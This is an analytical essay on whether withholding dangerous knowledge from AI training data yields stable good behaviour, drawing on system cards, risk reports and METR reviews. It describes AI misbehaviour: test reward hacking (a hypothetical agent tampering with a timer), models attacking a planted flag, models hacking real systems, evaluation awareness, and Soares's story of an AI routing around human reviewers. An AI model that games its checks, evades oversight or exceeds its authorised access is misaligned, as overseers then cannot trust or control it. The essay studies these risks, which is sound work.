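# Whether withholding dangerous knowledge from an AI makes its good behaviour stable or only postpones the problem

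## How a model comes to know things, and what developers leave out

A large language model is a program trained to predict text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and most of what the finished model knows about subjects such as chemistry or contract law comes from that writing. Developers can therefore partly control what a model knows by deleting material they consider dangerous before training starts. Researchers call this data filtering.

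Some people want to make AI safer by withholding dangerous knowledge from it. A model that has never read how to make a pathogen more lethal will be little help to a terrorist trying to do so, and a model that knows nothing about how its developers test it will have trouble cheating on the tests. But a capable model can search the web, reason from what it already knows and be trained further, so it may well acquire the missing knowledge later. Withholding that knowledge might make the model's good behaviour stable, or it might only delay finding out how the model behaves once it knows.

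The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, gives the example that a model trained on virology papers may be better at helping with harmful biology. If a developer deletes those papers before training, the model might be unable to answer dangerous questions. But if the developer then adds a search tool because customers want one, the model could look up the papers and answer from them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment on filtering text related to biological threats, found a similar result. The filtered models had no dangerous knowledge of their own but could still use it when the researchers supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

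With the search tool, the model can learn what the filter was meant to keep from it. After reading the papers, it might still refuse to help the terrorist, depending on its values, which the filter did not change.

### Four routes

A model's lasting knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training changes those numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats. The weights come to store facts because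 facts improve prediction. For example, a model that has learned which protein a virus uses to enter a cell will better predict the text of the next virology paper.

Midtraining is a shorter run on selected text, which some papers call annealing. It works in the same way.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that knowledge of a subject normally spreads across the whole network. This is a large part of why leaving it out before training looks more attractive than removing it afterwards. Even when developers filter the data first, they have only loose control over what a model learns. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes had knowledge that seemed to be nowhere in their training data, and that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. A filter that works on whole documents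 must either let such a passage through or discard the good text around it.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers show it examples of good answers, then have it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that go well. Both steps change the weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers trained a separate copy of their pretrained model on the principles it should follow, then used that copy and a more capable one as joint teachers for the final version.

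Post-training is mostly meant to shape a model's conduct, but it also adds knowledge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its models learn through reward to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. A model may discover a trick this way that never appeared in any document, so no filter on documents could have caught it. Safety training can also bring back the kind of knowledge a filter might remove. OpenAI teaches GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to spot prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a web page or an email. It is hard to see how anyone could teach that without describing the attack.

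Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. The developer can do it, and so can anyone else who has the weights, which means anyone with suitable hardware once a company publishes them. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) starts from the problem that a limit on what an open-weight model knows has to survive people willing to train the knowledge back in. The relearning cost is the data, computing and effort they need to do that.

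Context is the text a model can see while it works, including the user's message, attached files, search results and its own reasoning so far. Models learn from this text in a practical sense, even though it doesn't change their weights. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes in-context learning as the ability to pick up a new task solely from examples in the context. The model loses what it learned this way when the conversation ends.

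What a model reads in a conversation is mostly gone when the conversation ends, but some agents keep notes from one session to the next and read them back in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a model that risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which held a solution. Conversations can also become training text, so what a model reads in one could end up in its successor's weights. OpenAI lists information that users provide among the data sources for GPT-5.6, an earlier model than Astra.

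Developers can filter the data they use in pretraining, midtraining and their own post-training. This filtering does not control what outsiders do with published weights or what a search engine returns.

### What people want to withhold, and why

The proposals respond to two different fears. One is misuse, where a person wants to do harm and the model helps. The other is misalignment, where the model, without being asked, does something its developers and users did not want.

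In its tests of Astra, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the solver must capture a hidden "flag", and planted a second flag in the machinery that ran the test, where the model had no legitimate reason to go. At maximum reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of these cases. GPT-6 Astra, which is the better hacker, never did. OpenAI warns that two planted targets are thin evidence about other situations, and the models' awareness of being tested also complicates the result. Still, the model with more dangerous knowledge behaved better, so what a model knows how to do and what it tends to do (its propensity) can evidently move in opposite directions.

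Most filtering research concerns hazardous technical facts: how to enhance a virus, make a chemical weapon or break into a network. The main reason is to prevent misuse, since a person who lacks this knowledge has to look elsewhere if the model lacks it too. The most concrete list is for cybersecurity and comes from *On excluding dangerous information from training*, an online post by someone with a background in that field. It includes published vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them, hacking tools and, more debatably, technical details of real attacks. The author argues that a small classifier could easily find such text and that most legitimate users would never miss it.

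One reader of the post objected that a model ignorant of vulnerabilities will write insecure code, which people then put on the internet. The author replied that the model can still learn about common bugs, which safe programming requires, but that the techniques attackers use to exploit those bugs are irrelevant to most programmers. This is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original list of what to leave out, which had included whole classes of vulnerability.

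The same post gives a reason for withholding these facts that concerns misalignment. A model that wanted to escape its developers' control would find hacking useful, for example. If developers had withheld that skill, the model would have to learn it online or invent it unaided. The author expected both abilities to arrive later than other sources of danger, which would give safety researchers more time. Much of that time has passed. OpenAI reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This doesn't directly test the post's claim, since nothing suggests that OpenAI kept Astra ignorant of hacking. But it is no longer safe to assume that a model can't look things up and work things out.

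The reason to leave out **information about how AIs are tested and overseen** is almost entirely misalignment. The proposal to do so dates from 2023 and begins with a list of what a deceptive model would have to know. The model must know that it is in training, roughly how training changes it, how to tell a test from real use, and what its overseers hope to see. If they inspect its internal workings, it must also know that such methods exist and something about how they work. According to the proposal, a model that lacked most of this knowledge could hardly fool a competent team on its first try, and it could not deduce the missing pieces from a small or unrelated body of text.

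The crude version of the remedy was to remove machine-learning papers and the forums where alignment researchers write from the training data. This would make it harder to use AI for alignment research, so the proposed workaround was to filter first, check the resulting model for safety, and only then fine-tune it on the research under close monitoring.

Keeping documents out of training data is difficult in practice. Researchers can mark a sensitive document with a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets developers find and remove the document, but this works only if the author adds the string and the developer's software acts on it. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described how Anthropic had its model Claude review the company's risk report. Anthropic published Claude's criticisms, which included that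 a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. In any case, current models already know about evaluations. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 shows significant rates of awareness that it is being evaluated, and that it does not always express this awareness.

Then there are **descriptions of misconduct**, above all stories and reports in which AIs lie, scheme or turn on people. The concern is that these texts make a model more inclined to misbehave, even though it could learn how to lie without them. A text predictor learns how characters of a given sort tend to behave, and post-training then trains it to play the role of an AI. If most of the AIs it read about were treacherous, it may behave somewhat that way itself. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, and it is why some researchers put canary strings on records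 of models that pretended to share their trainers' aims.

The three proposals would fail in different ways if a model later found the text that had been left out. A recipe for a pathogen is about as dangerous when the model finds it later as it would have been from the start. But if a model with settled habits finds a single story about a murderous robot in a search result, that is probably less of a threat than thousands of such stories in pretraining.

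### What companies filter today

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most frontier labs, the companies building the most capable models, use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. It is harder to establish what they remove. OpenAI says it filtered GPT-6 Astra's training data "including to reduce personal information", but names no other category. For GPT-5.6, it said it filtered data to "mitigate potential risks", without naming the risks. OpenAI also lists the composition of its pretraining data among the things it improved for Astra's alignment, which could mean withholding text, adding better text, or both.

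Anthropic is just as brief about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It reports using several methods of cleaning and filtering, "including deduplication and classification", but doesn't say what the classifiers looked for. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) saw no meaningful change in the equivalent passage for the next version in November. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from 2025, lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering. The makers of Beam give more detail. They removed duplicates, personal data and content that is "not safe for work", and they say that detection tailored to individual harms will come in future.

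Anthropic has studied the stronger kind of filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. Whatever filtering the company has since used for its products, they still have dangerous knowledge. It treats Mythos 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, and thinks the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has the same weights but adds classifiers that step in when a conversation turns to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

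The main protection against misuse today is restricting access to knowledge the model has. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. Refusal training and classifiers both suppress it, so a determined attacker who gets past them finds the knowledge intact.

Companies have practical reasons for preferring this to filtering. Filtering at scale is expensive and error-prone, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it can damage the quality of the data. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because one training run produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A vetted biosecurity laboratory needs a model that can discuss advanced virology, but the public version should not be able to, so a company that relied on filtering would have to pay for two enormous training runs. Anthropic and the research firm AE Studio have tried to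 avoid this by directing what a model learns from each dangerous subject into a separate block of neurons that the developer can delete. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

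## Behaving well for lack of knowledge, and behaving well despite it

A model that can't help a poisoner because the knowledge was filtered out may look the same from outside as one that has the knowledge and refuses to help. Saying exactly how they differ requires a definition.

Let K stand for everything a model knows at a given moment, whether from its weights or from its context. K grows whenever the model reads something new, reasons its way to a new conclusion or goes through more training. Let R(K) be the set of all states of knowledge the model can realistically reach from K, including K itself. Write G(S) for "the model behaves well in state S". Then:

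- Behaviour is **stable** if G(S) holds for every S in R(K).
- Behaviour is **ignorance-dependent** if G(K) holds but G(K + k) fails, where k is some item the developers withheld.

A model's good behaviour can depend on its not having some dangerous knowledge and still be stable, if the model has no realistic way of getting that knowledge. Anyone who relies on filtering alone is betting that it has no such way. Behaviour can also be unstable when nobody has withheld anything, for instance because a user talks the model out of its good habits with a clever argument.

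A model may also behave well after learning k₁ alone or k₂ alone but badly after learning both, if one is a technique and the other is the place to use it. A developer who tests each item separately will miss this. Twenty withheld items have more than a million possible combinations, so nobody will test them all.

Finally, models are partly random, and one that behaves well a thousand times may behave badly the next time. In practice, G(S) has to mean that bad conduct in state S is rarer than some limit, which should be very low if that conduct could kill many people.

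### One request, four models

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a slow program, and an automatic timer will measure the result. The agent could honestly improve the program, or it could cheat by tampering with the timer so that it reports a shorter time. The timer is in a protected part of the system, so to tamper with it the agent would need to know how to get past the protection.

Four models get the job:

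- The *incapable* model would tamper if it could, but its developers filtered the technique out of its training data.
- The *innocent* model has the technical skill, but nothing it has read describes anyone cheating on a measurement, and it has never come up with the idea.
- The *drilled* model has both the skill and the idea. Its developers trained it on thousands of examples in which the right answer was to leave the timer alone.
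- The *understanding* model also has both. It leaves the timer alone because a false reading would mislead the people who asked for a faster program.

An ordinary test would give each model a hundred slow programs and count how often it touched the timer. All four would score zero, and they might even write equally fast programs.

Further tests can separate the incapable model from the innocent one. If the testers put a description of the technique in the context, the incapable model starts to tamper. To test the innocent model, they need to add something different, such as an article about engineers who rigged a benchmark. Nobody can say whether it will copy the engineers until someone runs the test, and its good record is not evidence either way.

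The drilled model will pass both tests, because its training covered them. To catch it, the testers must change the form of the cheating. They could let it alter a log file that the timer reads, or tell it that the tampering is a classroom exercise. Siddiqui and colleagues note that attackers often get past a model's training by presenting a harmful request as educational.

It also helps to include a case where touching the timer is right. If the timer is broken and the company asks for a repair, the model that understands why tampering is wrong will fix it, while the drilled model may refuse. A model that refuses harmless requests after safety training has probably learned what forbidden requests look like but not what is wrong with them.

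These tests can mislead. If the testers supply the technique by fine-tuning, they may change the model's values along with its knowledge, so it is cleaner to put the technique in the context. A model that fails to tamper may also have the skill without showing it, so a tester could mistake a drilled model for an incapable one. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that current benchmarks often miss abilities that fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt can bring back, and they regard certifying that an ability is absent as an open problem.

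The hardest knowledge to give a model is that nobody is testing it. A model might behave well only while it suspects a test, and every attempt to check this is itself a test. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Its main objection was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. It also noted some mild misbehaviour that those tests had not caught.

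### Hard cases for the definition

The innocent model resembles a person who has never met temptation. The poet John Milton considered such people in *Areopagitica*, his 1644 pamphlet against a law that required a licence to print a book. "I cannot praise a fugitive and cloistered virtue," he wrote. He argued that someone who doesn't know evil cannot choose good over it, and that people are impure to begin with and become better only through trial. He concluded that keeping bad books from readers would not make them virtuous. He also argued that if God had made Adam unable to disobey, Adam would have been "a mere artificial Adam", a kind of puppet, and his obedience would have earned no credit.

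Milton's argument only partly applies to models. He wanted to know who deserves praise, whereas a developer wants to know what the model will do next. For that purpose, a model that behaves well only because it can't do otherwise is good enough, as long as nobody else can take control of it. Milton also thought that trial improves people, but tempting a finished model doesn't change its weights. The trial reveals the model's character without improving it, unless the developers then train the model on what they found.

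An old reply to Milton is that avoiding temptation can be wise. A recovering alcoholic who keeps no drink in the house is behaving sensibly, but they are acting on what they know about drink and their own weakness. They would probably also cross the road to avoid a new bar. With a filtered model, it is the developers who are being prudent. If the missing text turns up in a search result, the model has no habit of avoiding it unless someone has trained it to.

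So under this definition, a clean record alone doesn't show whether an untempted person's or model's good behaviour is stable or depends on ignorance. There is a fact about how they would act if tempted, but nobody has found it out.

**Good conduct that needs knowledge** is a different case. Suppose someone asks a model which cleaning products to mix for a stubborn stain. To answer safely, the model has to know that bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas when mixed. Needing this knowledge doesn't make its good behaviour unstable, because stability concerns what happens when the model learns more. If a filter had removed the fact, the model might give bad advice from the start, and there would be no good behaviour to classify as stable or ignorance-dependent. How often knowledge of harm helps a model avoid it is an empirical question.

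Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The instructions said that the tests were simulations with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. If the models believed the instructions, knowing the truth might have stopped them. If they noticed that the systems were real and carried on, knowledge would not have helped, and the fault lay in their dispositions.

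People have disagreed about which reading is fair. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, one of which concerns a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

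The last hard case is **a model that chooses not to look something up**. Suppose a model could find a dangerous recipe in seconds with its search tool but declines to search for it. R(K) is better taken to include everything the model could come to know by any realistic route, and that includes the recipe, because a user can paste it into the conversation. The decision not to search then counts as part of the model's behaviour. On this reading, a model that would misuse the recipe once it had it is still ignorance-dependent, however reliably it avoids looking. Its restraint is still useful because it closes one of the routes.

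Avoiding knowledge can also be a fault. For example, an agent in a hacking test might decline to check whether its target is real, even though a careful person would want it to check.

### When a safety case rests on what models cannot do

METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a real example of safety that comes mostly from limits on ability. The report argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. It gave several separate reasons, including that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do serious things without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

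A model might be safe because it is too weak to do much damage unseen, even if its values are poor. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the report's overall conclusion was probably right and that the risk as of July 2026 was low. But they credited the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

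The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The review assesses the quality of the evidence and doesn't show that the models had bad values.

Nobody had deliberately withheld the abilities these models lacked, so this isn't a case of filtering, but the same logic applies. The models behaved acceptably, or at least harmlessly, with the abilities they had, which is weak evidence of how they would behave with more. Nobody needs to seek out the missing abilities, either, because developers are working to add them to the next model.

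The safety margin seems to be shrinking. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities. In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to the same commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, so they could no longer measure how much the models were improving.

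In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. In a June progress report, METR (2026) says that current agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take a person weeks. The report treats what agents can do and whether they would attempt harm as separate questions. This is right because an answer to the first can go out of date with the next release while the second remains unanswered.

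Inability is still a reasonable basis for calling a model safe, because while it lasts, it protects people even if the developers are wrong about the model's values. Siddiqui and colleagues argue against relying on alignment alone, partly because the right behaviour for an aligned model depends on context. A well-meaning model should explain some things to a vaccine researcher that it would not explain to a terrorist, so a terrorist has a reason to pose as a researcher. They want hard limits on a few capabilities as a backstop. Even the understanding model in the timer example could be fooled by a convincing lie, but it couldn't reveal a technique it didn't know.

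### Why the answer comes in degrees

Whether withholding knowledge makes good behaviour stable or only postpones the problem depends partly on how large R(K) is, which can differ between deployments of the same weights. A model's good behaviour could be stable when it runs as a chatbot with no tools, but unstable when it runs as an agent with web access and a long memory.

Companies can also be wrong about how large R(K) is, because it is much harder to verify a limit on what a model can reach than to set one. In Anthropic's hacking tests, everyone thought the models had no internet access. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed another set of tests with internet access, which included the fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

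It also matters how hard it is to reach k. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model never misbehaves without k but misbehaves in 40% of sessions once it has it. If the model comes across k in one session in ten thousand, a million sessions will produce about 40 bad ones. If a new search tool raises that to one session in a hundred, they will produce about 4,000. The model's values are the same in both cases, and strictly speaking its behaviour was unstable all along, but most people would care a great deal about the difference.

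This average is useful when a model comes across knowledge by accident, but not when someone is trying to supply it. An attacker picks the worst state they have the resources to reach, not a random session, and one success may be enough. The risk then depends on how the resources needed for relearning compare with those the attacker has. Pasting in a document takes almost no effort, while training a missing skill into open weights can be expensive. Siddiqui and colleagues defend imperfect removal on the grounds that even if a rich and determined attacker can recover the knowledge, most realistic attackers have limited resources, and many of them will fail.

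Withheld knowledge can also become easier to obtain as models improve. A better model can search more skilfully and reason further from what it already knows, so it may easily obtain something its predecessor could not, even if the developers filter both in the same way.

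## The argument that a capable learner will acquire the missing concepts anyway

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as their developers intend, expect withheld knowledge to find its way back into any system capable enough to be useful. They seldom spell the argument out in full, but it needs four premises:

1. A useful AI system goes on learning after its developers have finished training it.
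2. The withheld item is within the system's reach, because somebody has recorded it or because the system can work it out.
3. The system will come across the item or go looking for it.
4. Good behaviour that depended on the item's absence then stops.

If all four are true, withholding only postpones the trouble. The first three imply that the model will move from K to K + k, whether its values are excellent or terrible, and only the fourth concerns its behaviour.

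### Systems that go on learning

The main reason to expect continued learning is commercial. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, imagines employing someone with anterograde amnesia, a rare condition in which brain damage leaves old knowledge intact but prevents new memories. Such a person could follow written instructions. But even data entry has recurring errors and odd cases that an ordinary employee soon learns to spot, often after one hint, such as which two fields people tend to swap. The person with amnesia would need that hint every morning. A model without memory has much the same problem, and its employer also pays for the computing each time it works out the same answer.

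Herd describes three ways to give a model memory: the surrounding software can keep a running summary of the task in the model's context, it can store past work in a database and retrieve whatever seems relevant, or developers can fine-tune the model on what it has learned. In April 2025 Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, which he blamed more on agents' general incompetence than on a lack of memory technology.

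Agents have become far more competent since then, and companies are working on their memory. The founders of Engram, a start-up, say in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Memory and Continual Learning* that they want to build a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that it knows a company the way an employee of several years does. An investor's podcast is poor evidence that this works, but it suggests that people will pay for it.

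The best objection is that developers choose whether a system learns, and what form the learning takes. Many useful systems, such as a program that translates menus, don't need to remember anything. Companies also have a practical reason to keep learning out of the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI improved ChatGPT's ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations, and commenters under Herd's post tried to guess how it worked. One pointed out that a model tuned to a single user can run only on the machines that hold it, so the company couldn't send that user's requests to whichever machine was idle. Another, who writes as gwern, noted that ChatGPT recalled something from an earlier session either fully or not at all, which suggested that it was looking up stored text.

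Developers can read and delete stored text. A classifier can search an agent's notes for a withheld recipe much as it would search training data, whereas removing a recipe from the weights requires unlearning, which is harder. So the agents that companies most want to sell will probably go on learning, but perhaps in a form that developers can supervise. Herd doubts that developers could supervise this learning cleanly. An agent's notes might record where to file a report, how to hide an action from its supervisor, or that AI agents are a kind of person, and it is hard to block the worrying lessons without also blocking useful ones.

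### What a system can work out for itself

Much of the material that people want to withhold is already on the internet, where a system with a search tool can reach it. The outcome is less clear for knowledge that the system can't look up.

Suppose some mathematicians spend a month shut in a building with only pens and paper. They will leave knowing more mathematics than they arrived with, although no new information came in. One explanation is that they generated ideas, selected the ones that held up, and accumulated them, so that later ideas could build on earlier ones. Natural selection does something similar with genes.

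Machines can already learn concepts they were not taught when something outside them marks their answers. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. Proof-checking software can mark answers in mathematics. Nothing comparable exists for military strategy or running a business, where people must rely on judgement, a trained sense of whether an idea is coherent. That judgement can improve with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers.

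Some researchers conclude that a system with all three abilities in every field could go arbitrarily far beyond its training data. Filtering that data would then remove some of the ideas the system starts with, but not its ability to produce more. People had to work out the contents of every virology paper before anyone could read it.

The people who first discovered the missing concepts usually needed a laboratory, and a model that can only think can't run experiments. Those who make the argument reply that researchers also need judgement to choose which experiments are worth running, and that many answers are already in published papers that nobody has analysed well. This is a reasonable reply, but it only reduces the number of experiments needed, and some would still have to be run.

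When this argument appeared in 2025, its proponent thought that public models lacked the full set of abilities, mainly because they didn't accumulate knowledge. A model could reject a bad idea during a conversation, but doing so didn't change its permanent knowledge. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, so they can clearly generate and select new ideas in that field. Whether a system keeps what it finds still depends on the memory its developers give it.

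Optimists reply that progress has been continuous. Each generation of models is somewhat better than the last, and developers can study it and fix the problems they find before they build the next. Given that record, it would be surprising if a model suddenly reconstructed everything its developers had withheld.

Defenders of the argument think this record concerns a different kind of progress. Models have improved because people gave them more data, bigger networks and better training. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the brains they had 100,000 years ago, and without help from outside the species. Defenders allow that the equivalent change in AI could take a couple of years, but they fear developers would waste that time.

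For withheld knowledge, this dispute is mostly about how much warning developers will get. If the ability to reconstruct missing ideas grows gradually, developers will first see it in models that recover partial or harmless items. If it arrives abruptly, a model could show no sign of the knowledge in any test shortly before it reconstructs it. Gradual growth would make the problem easier to prepare for, but it wouldn't stop the knowledge from coming back.

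A better objection is that a learner can't work out some facts by reasoning alone. The 2023 proposal to keep information about testing and oversight out of training data relies on this, though by its own account a system with most of the internet to work from could derive almost all of what was missing.

A capable learner could infer general ideas much more easily than details. A model could easily guess that developers test their products before release, because most manufacturers do. It would have more trouble guessing which tests a particular company runs, what score would alarm the staff, or whether anyone inspects the model's internal activity. General knowledge doesn't settle these details, because people could have chosen them differently. The proposal would keep the exact test protocols even from AI systems that developers trust enough to help with safety research.

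Suppose a deceptive model must be right about ten independent yes-or-no details of this kind. If it guesses blindly, it will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts (2¹⁰ is 1,024). If it has a 90% chance of inferring each one correctly, it will get all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The proposal assumes that a misaligned AI gets only one attempt, so withholding these details would give real protection if the model had to guess them, but not if it could infer them this well.

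There are also things that no amount of intelligence can predict. *The Power of Intelligence* gives the example of chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a forecaster who measures today's conditions a thousand times more precisely can forecast only about ten days further ahead. Most withheld facts aren't chaotic, but the evidence available to the model still leaves many of them undetermined.

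In an online discussion of a related idea, removing dangerous knowledge from models, one participant thought that even an early AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) would reason and learn, and so would "rapidly rediscover any concepts" missing from its training. In their view, developers could prevent this only by leaving out the ability to learn, which would make the system much less useful. They still saw some value in filtering, but expected it to fail before AI became truly dangerous, so other safety methods would have to take over. The person who had suggested removing the knowledge agreed that it was a stopgap against misuse.

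This argument is convincing for concepts but much less so for details. Nearly everything people write about politics, sport, war and marriage contains traces of the concept of deception, so a good reasoner could probably reconstruct it even if developers deleted every passage that used the word. The same reasoner could not work out the password to a company's server, because other writing contains no trace of it. A technique in virology falls somewhere between these two cases.

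A deployed system can also learn such details by observing the people who oversee it. For example, a model that could never have deduced that a human reviews its longest answers may still detect that those answers take longer to come back.

### How long it takes to come across the item

A model may read the missing item while working. Suppose the chance of this is p on each task, independently of the others. After n tasks, the chance that it has happened at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance after 10,000 tasks is about 63%. The chance is below 100% because some models will have met the item more than once and others not at all.

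How much this matters depends heavily on memory. A model that forgets everything after each task has the item only during tasks in which it encounters it, while a model that remembers also has it during every later task. The table gives the average number of tasks each model would carry out while it has the item.

| Tasks completed | Chance of at least one exposure | Tasks done with the item, if the model forgets | Tasks done with the item, if it remembers |
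|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 3,700 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 | 20,500 |

After 10,000 tasks, a model with memory and one without are equally likely to have met the item, but the model with memory will have had it available for thousands of times as many tasks. Copies that share a memory acquire the item sooner. If a thousand copies of an agent each do ten tasks a day and write to the same notes, the group reaches 10,000 tasks on its first day, and one copy's exposure makes the item available to all of them. A single copy with private notes would take almost three years to do as many tasks.

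Filtering what the model reads while it works helps a lot. If a filter on search results and attached files catches 99% of exposures, p falls to one in a million and the chance of exposure after 10,000 tasks falls to 1%. The chance doesn't return to 63% until the model has done a million tasks. An agent that did 100 tasks a day would take 27 years to get there, by which time its developers would surely have replaced it. The filter still only postpones exposure, since any constant chance above zero brings exposure closer to certainty as the tasks add up, but the delay may be longer than the time the model is in use.

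Tasks also do not all carry the same risk, and this is the best objection to the premise. An agent that processes invoices may never meet a paper on virus engineering, while one that assists biologists might meet several in a month. Suppose that one agent in ten faces a chance of 1 in 1,000 on each task and the other nine face none. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but after 10,000 tasks only about 10% of the agents will have met the item, instead of the 63% expected if all faced the same risk. Developers could then concentrate their precautions on the agents that work near the dangerous subject.

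This arithmetic does not apply to a system that actively searches for the missing information. An agent that needs it to finish its job may find it on the first day.

### The laboratory story in "Deep Deceptiveness"

*Deep Deceptiveness* (Nate Soares, 2023) tells a story about how an AI might start looking for something its developers never wanted it to think about. The AI is designing a microbe with a diamond-like shell, and it sends experiments to a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has developed an internal mechanism that shuts down any line of thought leading toward deception.

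The AI prepares an unusually long batch of instructions for the laboratory. It checks the plan by simplifying it and looking for flaws in the simple version, a method that training has recently rewarded. It finds that very long instructions delay the laboratory's responses, and that the delays grow faster than the length of the instructions. Extrapolating from this, the AI estimates a more than 1% chance that the new batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

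In fact the delays come from people reading the long batches and deciding whether to discard them. The AI can't remember any discarded batches, because its developers kept them out of its memory so that it wouldn't learn to resist interruption. It therefore has no evidence that discarding a batch is harmless, and the delays it does remember look to it like the start of a disaster.

The blocking mechanism stops the AI from wondering, as a person might at this point, how to rewrite the instructions so that nobody would review them. But the AI can still investigate obstacles in general, a habit the developers couldn't remove without making it useless. One of its processes finds that unfamiliar instructions also cause delays, and that the delays vary with the kind of questions the operators are asking that day. Then the process stalls, because its next thoughts would be about getting around the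 operators. A second process, which monitors the first, treats the stall as a fault and restarts the work, which stalls again.

The monitoring process next tries a technique that has worked on other problems. It translates the situation into an abstract network of points and weighted connections, a format the AI also uses for strategy games and routing traffic. Some of the points represent operators, and the weights represent how carefully each operator tends to check. An ordinary search through the network produces a plan to wait for a particular weekday and to send a dozen or so small requests first.

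The AI can now get its instructions past the reviewers. The blocking mechanism never reacted, because nobody had trained it on networks. When the AI translates the plan back into laboratory terms, it finds it had all the relevant knowledge from the start, so it begins to investigate why it can't think normally about certain subjects.

Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to think like this. He argues that the usefulness of deception is a fact about the AI's situation, and that a good problem-solver will tend to find useful facts one way or another. Each step in the story is harmless and valuable elsewhere, so training against the steps would cripple the system. He sees two ways out. Developers could build an AI whose aims wouldn't benefit from deceiving anyone, or they could understand its thinking well enough to be sure that it never combines the steps into deception.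 He thinks the second is possible in principle but much harder than people assume.

After reading a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why an AI with a blocked thought would turn to something as exotic as a network, when there would presumably be a more mundane way around. Soares called this a fair question and left it open. The question challenges his central example but also supports his argument, since an easier detour would make the block even weaker. Xu also thought that most people who want honest AI plan to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, rather than simply punish deceptive behaviour. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major companies who thought simple punishment might work, and that shallow training in honest reporting would run into similar trouble.

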